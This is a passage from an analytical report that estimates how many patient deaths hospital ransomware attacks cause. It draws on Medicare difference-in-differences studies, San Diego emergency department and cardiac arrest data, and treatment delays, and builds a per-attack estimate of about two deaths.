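The new comparison group probably explains much of that higher risk. The working paper compared attacked hospitals with all general hospitals elsewhere in the state. The article keeps only the 873 of those 1,926 hospitals that match, and the number of hospital stays in this comparison falls from 1.7 million to about 280,000. The estimate from the same-state comparison rose by two thirds, while the estimate from the comparison with later-attacked hospitals rose by about a seventh. The same-state estimate deserves some suspicion because it depends so much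 on the choice of comparison hospitals, but it is somewhat reassuring that the comparison with later-attacked hospitals gave an effect above 1.2 points in both versions.

The range of 69 to 76 deaths leaves out statistical uncertainty, because its two ends are the best estimates from the two comparisons. In the first comparison, the standard error of 0.44 means that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points, or 22 to 116 deaths among 5,430 patients. The second comparison gives 28 to 124 deaths. Anyone using these figures to set a harm limit should use the wider ranges.

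### Severe attacks and patients at higher risk

Many attacks cause little disruption. The working paper reports separate results for the 31 attacks in which hospitals diverted ambulances or postponed scheduled care, according to news coverage. For these attacks, in-hospital mortality rose by 1.28 percentage points in one comparison and 1.87 in the other, a relative increase of 36 to 55 percent. For all attacks in the working paper, the increases were 0.77 and 1.23 points.

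If the attacks cause the deaths, more disruptive attacks should cause more of them, and the estimates fit that pattern. But their standard errors are 0.53 and 0.61 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. News coverage is also an imperfect measure of severity, because reporters may look harder at a hospital where patients have died.

For Black patients, the 2023 estimates are a rise of 2.20 to 2.27 points, or 62 to 73 percent. The researchers connect this with other studies in which Black patients fare worse than white patients when hospitals are under strain. Both sets of figures come from the version with the lower overall estimates, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.27 points in the published article, which come from a different analysis.

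Straw and colleagues report that the published article also found larger effects among patients in intensive care and patients with several illnesses. These patients' treatment changes most often and depends most on up-to-date test results. A hospital with many such patients could therefore have more deaths from an attack than its size alone would suggest.

### Did the patients die, or die in a different place?

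The most serious reason to doubt the death toll is that the researchers' own working paper shows no clear rise in deaths within 30 days. In-hospital mortality rose by 0.77 or 1.23 percentage points, but 30-day mortality rose by only 0.17 or 0.29, well within the range of chance. Readmissions did not rise either, and the subgroup results for severe attacks and for Black patients show the same pattern.

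An attack may change where some patients die without changing when they die. For example, a dying patient might be due to leave for a hospice on Tuesday and would die there on Thursday. If the attack delays the paperwork, the patient dies in the hospital on Thursday. In-hospital mortality rises by one death, although the patient lived just as long. Straw and colleagues quote a Reddit post by a clinician who needed six hours during an attack to move one patient to comfort care, so such delays do happen, but we can't tell from the post how common they are.

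Attacks may have hastened other deaths. An attack could kill a very ill patient who would otherwise have died two weeks later. That is a real harm, but a count of deaths over the whole month would not show it.

The 2023 point estimates for 30-day mortality imply about 9 to 16 extra deaths among the roughly 5,450 patients, instead of 42 to 67. But these estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.51 and 0.54 points, so the true change could lie between a fall of 0.8 points and a rise of 1.2 or 1.3. The data are consistent with no extra deaths, and also with all 42 to 67 in-hospital deaths being additional.

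In the working paper's main text, the 30 days run from discharge, but in the notes to its tables they run from admission. Some of the patients were admitted up to five weeks before the attack. If the count begins at admission, a patient who arrived 32 days before the attack and died because of it would not be counted as a 30-day death. Missing such deaths would bias the estimated effect on mortality towards zero.

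The published article's abstract mentions only in-hospital mortality. Its appendix gives no 30-day results for patients at attacked hospitals, although a note under a table about neighbouring hospitals still refers to them. Neither the abstract nor the appendix shows whether the earlier 30-day finding held after the comparison hospitals changed. The in-hospital estimate rose with that change, so the 30-day estimate may have changed too.

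In-hospital mortality can also miss deaths. A hospital that transfers its sickest patients elsewhere during an attack will record fewer deaths, and a patient who goes home with a missed diagnosis may die there. A 30-day measure would catch many of these cases, so it would be the better basis for counting excess deaths if it were more precise. For now, a calculation of deaths per attack needs a low estimate that assumes most of the in-hospital deaths would have occurred within the month anyway.

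### What the estimate leaves out

The attacks on the Universal Health Services chain and the Hackensack health system each affected many hospitals. In the working paper's count, the two largest attacks hit 22 and 11 hospitals, together a fifth of all those attacked. If these attacks had been unusually deadly, they could have produced the whole result. The published appendix repeats the analysis without the Universal Health Services and Hackensack attacks, and the effect falls only slightly, to 1.15 or 1.26 points.

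Excluding the large attacks has a greater effect on precision. The standard errors grow to 0.60 and 0.57 points, and the comparison with matched hospitals now narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The large attacks evidently don't explain the effect, but the evidence for it is noticeably weaker without them.

The estimate of 69 to 76 deaths, calculated from about 5,430 patients, evidently covers only people who were in an attacked hospital on the first day. It leaves out patients at neighbouring hospitals and those admitted to the attacked hospital during the following week, when the computers were often still down. For these later admissions, the working paper found a smaller rise in in-hospital mortality, 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points. The researchers trust this result less because the hospital may have been choosing which patients to admit by then.

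The Medicare figure also leaves out patients who weren't in traditional Medicare. Many older Americans have private Medicare plans, and most people under 65 have other insurance or none. The total number of deaths is therefore probably higher. But scaling up the figure by the number of patients alone would be wrong, because younger patients die in hospital much less often and an attack may add less to their risk. Assuming the same added risk is more reasonable for older patients in private plans, who resemble the people in the study more closely.

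Most of the attacks took place in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was already straining hospitals. The comparison hospitals were under pressure too, so the pandemic alone does not explain the effect. But an attack on an overfull hospital may kill more people than the same attack in a quieter year. Since then, hospitals have had time to practise working on paper and attackers have had time to improve their methods, so the effect in 2026 could be smaller or larger.

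### Heart-attack deaths after data breaches

Discussions of deadly cyberattacks sometimes cite Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019), but that older study examined what happened at American hospitals after data breaches, in which patients' records are lost, stolen or seen by someone without permission. Hospital computers usually keep working during a breach. Of the 311 breaches in the study, only 44 were hacking or other IT incidents, according to Security Magazine. Another 112 were unauthorised access or disclosure, and most of the others were thefts and losses.

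The researchers followed 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016 and also used difference-in-differences, but compared years instead of patient groups. After a breach, the time between a patient's arrival and the first electrocardiogram, the standard test for a heart attack, rose by as much as 2.7 minutes. Medical guidelines call for the test within ten minutes of arrival. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points.

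These effects lasted about three years. In Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019), Johnson argues that this duration suggests the cause is the security measures hospitals adopt afterwards, such as longer passwords and faster automatic log-outs. A doctor who has to log in again while a patient has chest pain loses time. The researchers could not determine which measures were responsible.

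An earlier version, Choi and Johnson's *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (2019), found that large breaches had no greater effect than small ones, and that hacking and theft had no greater effect than mistakes inside the hospital. This fits the explanation that the response to a breach causes the harm. It would also fit a hidden decline in management that led to both the breach and the deaths, although adjusting for several measures of patient safety did not change the result.

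The timing of the rise is hard to determine because Medicare publishes heart-attack mortality as a 36-month average, so a rise that lasted a single year would appear as a rise about a third as large in each of three years. Choi and Johnson suspect that the true effect lasted less than two years. Their paper also wrongly converts a rise of 0.34 to 0.45 percentage points into 34 to 45 extra deaths per 1,000 heart-attack patients, when the correct figure is 3.4 to 4.5. The later figure from Vanderbilt, up to 36 per 10,000, is consistent with the percentages.

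An estimate of ransomware's effects should not include heart-attack deaths that followed a lost laptop. But the breach study raises the possibility of a delayed effect, since hospitals tighten their security after ransomware too, and patients who arrive a year later may wait longer as a result. Neprash and colleagues could not have detected this because the Minnesota study covers only patients admitted around the time of the attack. In July 2026 Neprash's team received $2.4 million from the National Institutes of Health to study long-term effects at rural hospitals and at those that serve many poor patients, according to McDill's *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (2026). They will use the same attack database and Medicare data, and will also survey doctors who have worked through an attack.

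## Ambulance diversion, crowded neighbouring hospitals and delayed treatment

Most patients who can't go to an attacked hospital go to another one nearby. In their 2023 working paper, Neprash and colleagues found that emergency visits fell sharply at attacked hospitals but stayed level across the surrounding referral region, so neighbouring hospitals must have taken in nearly all the displaced patients. McGlave and colleagues counted at least one attacked hospital in 72 of the 306 referral regions in the United States between 2016 and 2021.

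Neighbouring hospitals still have working computers, but their staff must treat more patients without any extra beds. Any deaths that result from this crowding do not appear in the attacked hospital's records.

### Two emergency departments in San Diego

On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected Scripps Health, a San Diego system whose four hospitals had more than 1,300 beds and handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients. The hospitals lost access to their electronic records and imaging systems, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on their own health system, which was not attacked. It runs two large hospitals in the same county and handles 11 percent of the county's inpatients. They compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks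 before and after it, covering 19,857 emergency visits.

| At the two unattacked hospitals | Before | During the attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Patients who left against medical advice | 107 | 161 | 101 |
| Median wait for a treatment area, minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
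| Median time in the department for patients who were then admitted, hours | 10.2 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 percent and total visits by 15 percent, so the extra patients were probably sicker than the usual ones. The number who left before a doctor saw them more than doubled, and their share of all visits rose from 2.6 to 5.1 percent. The share of patients who came back within a week did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could only count returns to the same two departments, so it is hard to know what happened to the people who left.

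The paper labels several of these figures, including the ambulance arrivals, as means with standard deviations, but they are almost certainly four-week totals with percentages of visits. This affects the paper's conclusion that ambulance arrivals returned to normal after the attack. Their share of all visits fell back to normal, from 33.7 to 28.9 percent, but the number of arrivals was still 10 percent higher than before the attack.

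The later figures also make the size of the effect less certain. Emergency visits in June were still about 10 percent above the April level. People may have been catching up on postponed care, or visits may have been rising that spring for reasons unrelated to the attack. If visits were rising steadily anyway, the fair baseline is the midpoint of the before and after figures, and by that measure the attack added about 10 percent to visits and 29 percent to ambulance arrivals.

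Stroke care after arrival at the hospital did not slow during the attack. The median time from arrival to a brain scan was 19 minutes before the attack and 18 during it, although the number of confirmed strokes had doubled. Treatment with clot-dissolving drugs was no slower, but that comparison rests on only 5 patients before the attack and 9 during it. Staff seem to have prioritised the most urgent patients while others waited. However, these times are measured from arrival, so they exclude any delay in the ambulance.

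The total time that San Diego County hospitals spent on diversion rose from a median of 27 hours a day to 47. Part of that rise may come from the attacked hospitals. Clinicians told the researchers that the first two weeks were the worst, so the four-week averages probably understate the peak. Two other health systems, with six hospitals and 37 percent of the county's inpatients, did not supply data.

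### Visits to hospitals near other attacks

An attack that disrupts a quarter of a county's hospital care is an extreme case. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) examines disruptive attacks across California from 2014 to 2020. HealthDay's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (2024) reports that there were eight such attacks, on 15 hospitals. Emergency visits and admissions fell at the attacked hospitals and returned to normal within eight weeks, a slower recovery than the three weeks in the Medicare data.

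Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* reports that emergency visits at hospitals near those attacked went up for four weeks, peaking at just over 7 percent above normal. That is about half the rise in San Diego, which is unsurprising because the San Diego attack hit four hospitals, while the attacks in the study hit about two each on average.

Accounts of Abouk and Powell's study differ on whether nearby hospitals also admitted more patients. Drug Topics (2024) reports no significant change, while the review by Straw and colleagues describes an increase. The study is good evidence that crowding spreads to nearby hospitals after an ordinary attack, but it can't help count deaths because it did not examine patients' health (TechTarget, *Healthcare ransomware attacks lead to uptick in ED visits at nearby hospitals*).

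### Cardiac arrests during the San Diego attack

*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) gives the most alarming figures about neighbouring hospitals, drawn from cardiac arrest patients at the same two hospitals in San Diego. Among patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent before the attack to 4.5 percent during it, then recovered to about 42 percent. Good brain function here means having at most a moderate disability and being able to manage daily life independently.

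These percentages are based on very few people. Pham and colleagues give no confidence intervals for survival, so the table includes exact 95 percent intervals calculated from their counts.

| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | Patients | Survived to leave hospital | Survived with good brain function | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 4 | 4 | 12 to 74 percent |
| During the attack | 22 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 to 23 percent |
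| After | 12 | 5 | 5 | 15 to 72 percent |

Of the 22 patients in the periods before and after the attack combined, nine recovered with good brain function, compared with one of the 22 during the attack. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. If one more patient had recovered well during the attack, the difference from the month before would have narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

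The evidence on deaths is weaker. Nine patients survived in the two comparison periods and four during the attack, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the harm was severe brain damage in survivors, which a threshold based only on deaths would not count.

The evidence is stronger that the two hospitals received more of these patients than usual. Using four years of earlier data, Pham and colleagues forecast that the hospitals would receive 12 out-of-hospital cardiac arrests in May 2021 (95 percent interval 6.0 to 18.8), and they received 24. For all cardiac arrests, including those of patients already in hospital, the forecast was 27 (17.0 to 37.4) and the actual number was 41. Ambulance services recorded 258 arrests across the county during the attack and 225 before it, a rise that could be due to chance. Most of the extra patients would therefore have gone to another hospital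 in a normal month.

Pham and colleagues suggest that diversion may have lengthened ambulance journeys, but they lack complete journey times. Each of the two hospitals is less than a mile from one of the attacked ones, so the detour must have been short for many patients. Crowding is at least as plausible a cause. The average number of patients in intensive care rose from 66.5 to 77.4, and the number waiting in the emergency department for a bed elsewhere in the hospital rose from 14.5 to 25. Survival with good brain function also fell among patients whose hearts stopped inside the hospital, from 4 of 11 before the attack to 1 of 16 during it, and was 4 of 7 afterwards. Longer ambulance journeys can't directly explain that fall, although they may have made some of these patients sicker on arrival.

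The mix of patients may also have differed between periods. A defibrillator can correct some of the heart rhythms found in cardiac arrest, and patients with those rhythms are much more likely to recover. These rhythms accounted for 33 percent of cardiac arrests before the attack, 21 percent during it and 47 percent after. The drop during the attack may be due to chance or to delay, since a treatable rhythm tends to deteriorate into an untreatable one within minutes. The researchers also don't know how many patients got help from a bystander. The fall from 40 to 4.5 percent is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of the next attack.

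### Why a rise in deaths may not show up in the averages

Neprash and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Their published appendix covers Medicare patients who were already in an unattacked hospital in the same referral region when the attack began. In-hospital mortality among them rose by 0.13 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.15, on a base of 4.0 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.16 points to a rise of 0.42.

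Estimates for hospitals closer to the attack also showed no clear effect. For hospitals in the same health service area, which is smaller than a referral region, the estimate was 0.18 points with a standard error of 0.23. For the nearest neighbours it was 0.03 points with a standard error of 0.46, which is too imprecise to exclude a rise of nearly one point.

This can be true alongside the San Diego results mainly because the two studies follow different people. The appendix follows patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals when the attack began, so it can detect harm to them from crowding but leaves out diverted patients. The 2023 working paper did check patients whom neighbouring hospitals admitted during the first week, a group that includes diverted patients along with everyone else, and found no rise in deaths among them either. People who died in the emergency department before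 being admitted are probably missing from both analyses, because both follow hospital admissions.

Averaging also hides harm to small groups. The two San Diego hospitals admitted 1,722 patients from their emergency departments during the attack. Five extra deaths among them would raise the death rate by about 0.3 percentage points, which is within the interval Neprash and colleagues found. The San Diego attack was also unusually large. If one attack in four had an effect that size and the others had none, the average rise would be about 0.07 points, and a study with a standard error of 0.15 points could not distinguish that from zero.

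Some harm may come from treatment that patients did not get anywhere. In the areas around attacked hospitals, including the attacked hospitals themselves, the average complexity of inpatient treatment fell by about 4 percent in the first week. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients but may not have replaced all of the complex care, though hospitals may have safely postponed some of it.

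A result of "no detectable rise" among neighbouring hospitals' patients could still mean many deaths per attack, because a region has many more patients outside the attacked hospital than inside it. If the neighbours have ten times as many patients, a rise of 0.13 points among them would cause about as many deaths as a rise of 1.3 points in the attacked hospital, which is close to the main published estimate for attacked hospitals. With the same ratio of patients, the interval runs from no extra deaths at the neighbours to more than three times as many as at the attacked hospital. Leaving the neighbours out of the calculation assumes zero extra deaths there, which the data support no better than the high figure.

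### What delay does when there is no cyberattack

Few cyberattacks have good data, but other events that slow ambulances down may offer indirect evidence. City marathons are the best-known example. They close roads for a day, but the hospitals' computers keep working and patients don't choose when they have a heart attack, so differences in survival are easier to attribute to delay. Pham and colleagues cite a 2017 study of American marathons by Jena and colleagues as evidence that such events are associated with longer ambulance journeys and higher 30-day mortality. The 30-day measure also avoids the weaknesses of in-hospital mortality.

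Diversion also changes which hospital a patient reaches. *Impact of Cardiac Arrest Centers on the Survival of Patients*, a systematic review, compared specialised centres with other hospitals for people whose hearts had stopped. Across seven pooled studies, the odds of surviving with good brain function were 2.27 times as high at the specialised centres (95 percent interval 1.58 to 3.25). If 10 percent of patients recover this well at an ordinary hospital, that ratio corresponds to about 20 percent at a specialised centre.

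That figure doesn't adjust for differences between patients, and ambulance crews may take people with better prospects to the specialised centres. The advantage was also much clearer for patients whose heart rhythm a shock could correct. For the others, the odds ratio was 1.16, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.84, so there may be no benefit.

*Association between destination hospital level and outcomes in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients*, however, covers more than 12,600 people in Nagoya, Japan, where dispatchers help to choose the hospital. One month after their cardiac arrest, 1.9 percent of those taken to the top-level hospitals had good brain function, compared with 1.7 percent of those taken elsewhere, which was not a significant difference. The level of the hospital may still matter, because dispatchers who match patients to hospitals well could also produce this result. The Nagoya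 figures are far below the 40 percent that San Diego recorded before its attack. Rates this different must partly reflect which patients each study counts, so it would be a mistake to use a survival rate from one city in a calculation for another.

We can reasonably apply a result about delay to a cyberattack if the patients have the same emergency, the extra minutes are similar, and the receiving hospital is coping normally. The marathon evidence might fit a heart-attack patient whose ambulance drives past a hospital disabled by an attack to reach a quiet one. It fits badly when the second hospital is overcrowded, as in San Diego, or when the disruption lasts for weeks and exhausts staff. It provides very little evidence about a patient with a broken hip, who can usually wait a few more minutes without a greater risk of dying.

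In an invented example, an attack delays 60 people with heart emergencies, and the delay raises each one's risk of death by 2 percentage points. The expected number of extra deaths is 60 × 0.02, or 1.2. A real estimate would require knowing how many such patients crews diverted and how long each was delayed, but Pham and colleagues could not get complete journey times even for 22 patients.

Diversion may also save lives compared with taking patients to the attacked hospital. A stroke patient taken to a hospital with no working scanner could do worse than one who spends ten more minutes in an ambulance. Harm from diversion still counts as harm from the attack, even if the hospital was right to send ambulances away, because excess deaths are measured against a world with no attack.

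### Rural distances and two attacks in late 2026

*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), which uses the Minnesota team's attack database and Medicare data, found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times as far from a rural attacked hospital as from an urban one, in both distance and travel time. At that ratio, if diversion adds five minutes to an ambulance trip in a city, it would add 20 to 35 minutes in a rural area.

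| Fall in Medicare patients in the first week | Rural hospitals | Urban hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions | 14.7 percent | 16.9 percent |
| Outpatient visits | 35.3 percent | 22.0 percent |
| Emergency visits | 10.0 percent | 19.3 percent |

Emergency visits fell only about half as much at rural hospitals. One likely reason is that rural patients have no other hospital nearby, so more of them go to one whose computers are down. Given the distances, it is reasonable to infer that the danger is greater in rural areas, but the study measured visits and revenue and gives no figures for deaths.

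The 25-bed Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire was diverting ambulances by the morning of 9 November 2026, the day after its network trouble began. EMS1 reported on 3 December, more than three weeks later, that the diversion was still in force.

The emergency department stayed open throughout the first days, and emergency operations continued, according to *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026). The laboratory prioritised urgent tests and inpatients, while routine laboratory and radiology work stopped. Patients who needed specialised care had to transfer to another hospital. Extra patients went to Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, which in turn asked ambulance crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when they could.

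Monadnock had planned to restore its cancelled services by 30 November. It missed that date, and on 1 December its managers reported restoring only some smaller internal programs, according to McLaughlin. Federal law enforcement is investigating.

The University of New Mexico's health system diverted ambulances to other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe for two hours on 26 October, and suspended outpatient operations and appointments for the rest of the day. Greig notes that the health system has the state's only burn unit, only children's hospital and only top-level trauma centre. A patient with severe burns during those two hours would have had no equivalent hospital in New Mexico.

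The Monadnock diversion has lasted nearly 300 times as long as the one in New Mexico, but hours are a poor measure of harm. A 25-bed hospital may receive only a few ambulances a day, while a state's main trauma centre receives many, some carrying patients whom no other hospital nearby can treat as well. Neither hospital has published how many ambulances it turned away or what happened to the patients. Even with those figures, a hospital of Monadnock's size would have too few deaths in a month for anyone to detect a rise.

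### Interrupted cancer treatment and laboratory work

Patients who don't arrive by ambulance can also lose weeks of treatment, most clearly in radiotherapy. Doctors divide the total dose into small daily ones over several weeks, and a gap in the course gives surviving tumour cells time to multiply. Straw and colleagues describe five patients whose radiotherapy stopped during the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. The gap may have lowered each patient's chance of tumour control. These five cases show how the harm can arise, but they can't be used to estimate how often it leads to death.

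The best numbers on chemotherapy come from a study by Ades and colleagues, also in the review. Total outpatient visits at their cancer service fell by 41 percent immediately after the attack, and visits for infusions, the usual way of giving chemotherapy, fell at first by 63 percent. Staff had to ration treatment, giving priority to patients whose cancer was about to damage an organ or whose pain was getting worse. At other hospitals, doctors who had lost their chemotherapy software reconstructed doses from memory, which risks a toxic overdose.

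Laboratory delays also make cancer treatment dangerous, because patients on high doses of methotrexate, a chemotherapy drug, need frequent blood tests so that doctors can act before the drug poisons them. Slow tests affect emergency patients too. One hospital worker wrote on Reddit that results for troponin, a protein used to detect heart damage, were four hours late. After a 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, a British laboratory company, news outlets reported 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations.

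Other delays appear in the figures for imaging and surgery:

- Revenue from outpatient imaging at attacked American hospitals fell by 44 percent in the first week, according to the working paper by Neprash and colleagues.
- One breast-screening unit could not read its mammograms and missed the American 30-day limit for giving patients their results.
- After an attack in New Zealand, the number of patients who had waited four months for planned surgery rose by 25 percent.
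- Among patients with a broken hip in another of the reviewed studies, the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1 percent before an attack to 3.1 percent afterwards.

A scan missed in November might lead to a death two years later, which neither in-hospital mortality nor a 30-day count would include. To estimate such deaths, researchers would need to know how long each treatment was delayed and how much each week of delay shortens life for that disease. The 63 percent fall in infusion visits doesn't show either. Many patients may have had their infusion a few days later with no lasting effect, but a few may have died because of the delay. Until someone follows these patients for years, researchers estimating deaths per attack can only leave these deaths out and say that they have done so.

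### How to read the count of 316 harms

Most of these examples come from the review that Straw and colleagues published in September 2026, the broadest collection so far. It lists 316 harms to patients, 132 from the 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The reviewers found the posts by searching 3,408 health-related forums for terms connected with cyberattacks. Clinicians on the team read each of the 779 posts returned to decide whether it described a relevant harm.

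Each entry from the published studies is a distinct kind of harm and may represent one patient or thousands, so 316 is not the number of injured patients. The list gives equal weight to a newborn who went home without a birth certificate and the alleged death of a baby after a fault in fetal monitoring. Dividing 316 by the number of attacks would therefore produce a meaningless figure.

Comparisons between medical specialties are also unreliable. The reviewers assigned some harms to several specialties, so the totals overlap. Neurology has 30 Reddit posts, mostly because people with migraine and chronic pain could not get their usual prescriptions. These posts show a real problem, but their number depends on who uses Reddit and what they write about. The reviewers note that older patients, who suffer many of the harms from ransomware, may be less likely to post there.

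The reviewers also gave every study equal weight regardless of quality, and they didn't try to combine the results into one estimate because survival rates, cancelled appointments and personal accounts have no common scale. Two of the reviewers, Dameff and Tully, led the San Diego study of emergency departments and worked on the cardiac-arrest study. The review's citations of those two studies therefore don't independently confirm the San Diego evidence.

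One of the 59 studies, by Zhao and colleagues, compared a year that included a ransomware attack with years that did not, and found no difference in the number of patients, the severity of their injuries, their length of stay or mortality. Straw and colleagues suspect that standard measures like these are too coarse to detect the harms they collected. That is likely, because a few bad weeks have little effect on a yearly average. But one would expect the same result if the attack had killed nobody, and a list of harms without rates isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

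## Estimating the number of deaths per attack

The published estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients is about one death per ransomware attack. Including patients with other insurance raises this to about two, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 4. These estimates cover only patients who were already in an attacked hospital when the attack began. Counting later arrivals, patients at neighbouring hospitals and people who died months afterwards would raise the total, but the evidence about them is much weaker.

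### From 69 deaths to one per attack

The death tolls that Neprash and colleagues published imply that about 5,430 Medicare patients were at risk (69 ÷ 0.0127, or 76 ÷ 0.0140). The 2023 working paper reports 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, or 2.2 hospitals per attack, which gives the figures below.

| | Compared with matched hospitals | Compared with later-attacked hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare deaths, 2016 to 2021 | 69 | 76 |
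| Deaths per attack (÷ 74) | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Deaths per attacked hospital (÷ 163) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 95 percent interval, total deaths | 22 to 116 | 28 to 124 |
| 95 percent interval, deaths per attack | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.7 |

The team's publications differ slightly on the number of hospitals. The appendix to the published article describes 148, while a University of Minnesota summary of the team's rural study gives 43 rural and 117 urban hospitals, or 160 in total. With 148 hospitals, the estimate is 0.47 to 0.51 deaths per hospital. If the number of attacks is reduced in proportion, there are about 67 attacks, with 1.0 to 1.1 deaths each. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

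A rough check supports the figure of 5,430 patients. It averages about 37 Medicare patients per hospital across 148 hospitals on the day of the attack. According to the appendix, the attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions in 2019, or about nine a day. The number of patients in a hospital equals daily admissions times the average length of stay, so 37 patients implies a stay of about four days. Medicare stays average about five days, so the figure is plausible and perhaps a little low.

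The average number of deaths per attack depends heavily on how many hospitals each attack hits. The two largest attacks hit 33 of the 163 hospitals, and the other 72 hit 130, or 1.8 each. If every hospital had the same number of patients, those 72 attacks caused an average of 0.7 to 0.8 Medicare deaths each, based on the slightly smaller effects that the researchers found when they excluded the two largest. For an attack on a single hospital, 0.4 to 0.5 Medicare deaths is a better starting point than one death.

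Over the same period, ransomware became more likely to hit large organisations with several facilities, as Neprash, McGlave and colleagues found in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (2022). If that trend has continued, deaths per attack may have risen since 2021 even if deaths per hospital have not.

For the low estimate, the working paper's 30-day results imply only 0.1 to 0.2 extra deaths per attack.

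### From Medicare patients to everyone

One way to include patients without traditional Medicare is to divide the number of deaths an attack causes among traditional Medicare patients by that group's share of all hospital deaths. This works if an attack raises every group's risk of death by the same proportion.

The share of hospital deaths that occur among traditional Medicare patients is assumed to be about 41 percent, based on two rough national figures. About three quarters of Americans who die are 65 or older, and traditional Medicare covered roughly 55 percent of people on Medicare around 2021, while private plans covered the rest. Multiplying the Medicare figure by 2.4 therefore gives an estimate for all patients. This calculation assumes that hospital deaths have the same age mix as all deaths, and it ignores younger people with disabilities who are on Medicare. Hospital discharge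 records that separate the two kinds of Medicare would give a better figure for the share.

The assumption of equal proportions may also be wrong for younger patients. If attacks kill nobody under 65, the only deaths to add are those of older people in private plans, and the multiplier falls to 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.

A multiplier of two, which lies between these cases, gives about two deaths per attack, or just under one per hospital. The estimates range from 0.5 deaths per attack, using the lowest statistical estimate and the lower multiplier, to 4, using the highest estimate and the higher multiplier. Using the 30-day results lowers the bottom of the range to about 0.3.

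### Later arrivals, neighbouring hospitals and delayed deaths

Patients admitted to an attacked hospital during the first week face a smaller added risk of death, 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points according to the working paper. An average attacked hospital would normally admit 64 Medicare patients in a week. Admissions fall by about 17 percent during an attack, which leaves 53 patients per hospital, or 117 across the 2.2 hospitals in an average attack. The added risk therefore implies 0.5 to 0.6 extra deaths per attack among Medicare patients, and about one extra death among all patients. The working paper found no matching rise in these patients' deaths within 30 days, and the estimate excludes anyone admitted in the second or third week.

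The estimate of deaths at neighbouring hospitals depends more on the size of the region than on the size of the effect. McGlave and colleagues found that an attacked hospital had on average 7.9 percent of the admissions in its referral region. An average attack hits 2.2 hospitals. If they are all in the same region, the neighbouring hospitals have about five times as many patients as the attacked ones. If each is in a different region, the neighbours have about twelve times as many.

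The appendix's best estimate of 0.13 percentage points implies 0.5 to 1.1 extra Medicare deaths per attack at those neighbours. The top of the estimate's interval, 0.42 points, implies up to 3.7 extra deaths, and the bottom is below zero.

Nobody has measured the later deaths from postponed care, but even a tiny added risk could matter because postponements affect so many patients. Hillel Yaffe performed 100 fewer operations a week. If a hospital postpones 400 operations over four weeks and each delay raises the patient's risk of dying by a quarter of a percentage point, one additional death would be expected. The quarter-point increase is hypothetical, but no study so far could have detected an increase that small.

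| Patients | Medicare deaths per attack | Deaths per attack, all patients | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an attacked hospital when the attack began | 0.9 to 1.0 | About 2 (range 0.3 to 4) | Clear rise in hospital deaths, unclear at 30 days |
| Admitted to an attacked hospital in the first week | 0.5 to 0.6 | About 1 | Weaker, because the mix of patients may have changed |
| At neighbouring hospitals | 0.5 to 1.1 | 1 to 2 (range 0 to 9) | Cannot be told apart from zero |
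| Dying later from delayed care | Unknown | Unknown | No measurements |

The middle figures add up to four or five deaths per attack, but more than half of that total comes from weak evidence. The upper ends add up to about 14, which would be right only if every middle figure were far too low. Two deaths per attack is therefore the most defensible figure for setting a threshold. Anyone who uses it should also check whether the threshold would change if the figure were five.

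The case of the fifty hospitals is based on two deaths at each one, or 100 in total. On the main estimate, fifty average attacks on single hospitals would kill about 45 people. But those fifty hospitals lost their computers for three weeks, which is worse than average. In the working paper, attacks that diverted ambulances or postponed care raised in-hospital mortality by 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as the average attack. Scaling up by that ratio gives about 1.4 deaths per hospital, and including patients who arrived later would bring the number close to two.

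### Counting each patient once

Deaths in the different groups can be added together only if no patient belongs to more than one group. Suppose an attacked hospital transfers a patient to a neighbouring hospital on the second day, and the patient dies there. Researchers following everyone present at the attacked hospital on the first day would count that death, and researchers following the neighbouring hospital's admissions would count it again. Someone who goes home on the third day and returns on the sixth could also be included twice, as a patient present at the start and as a new admission.

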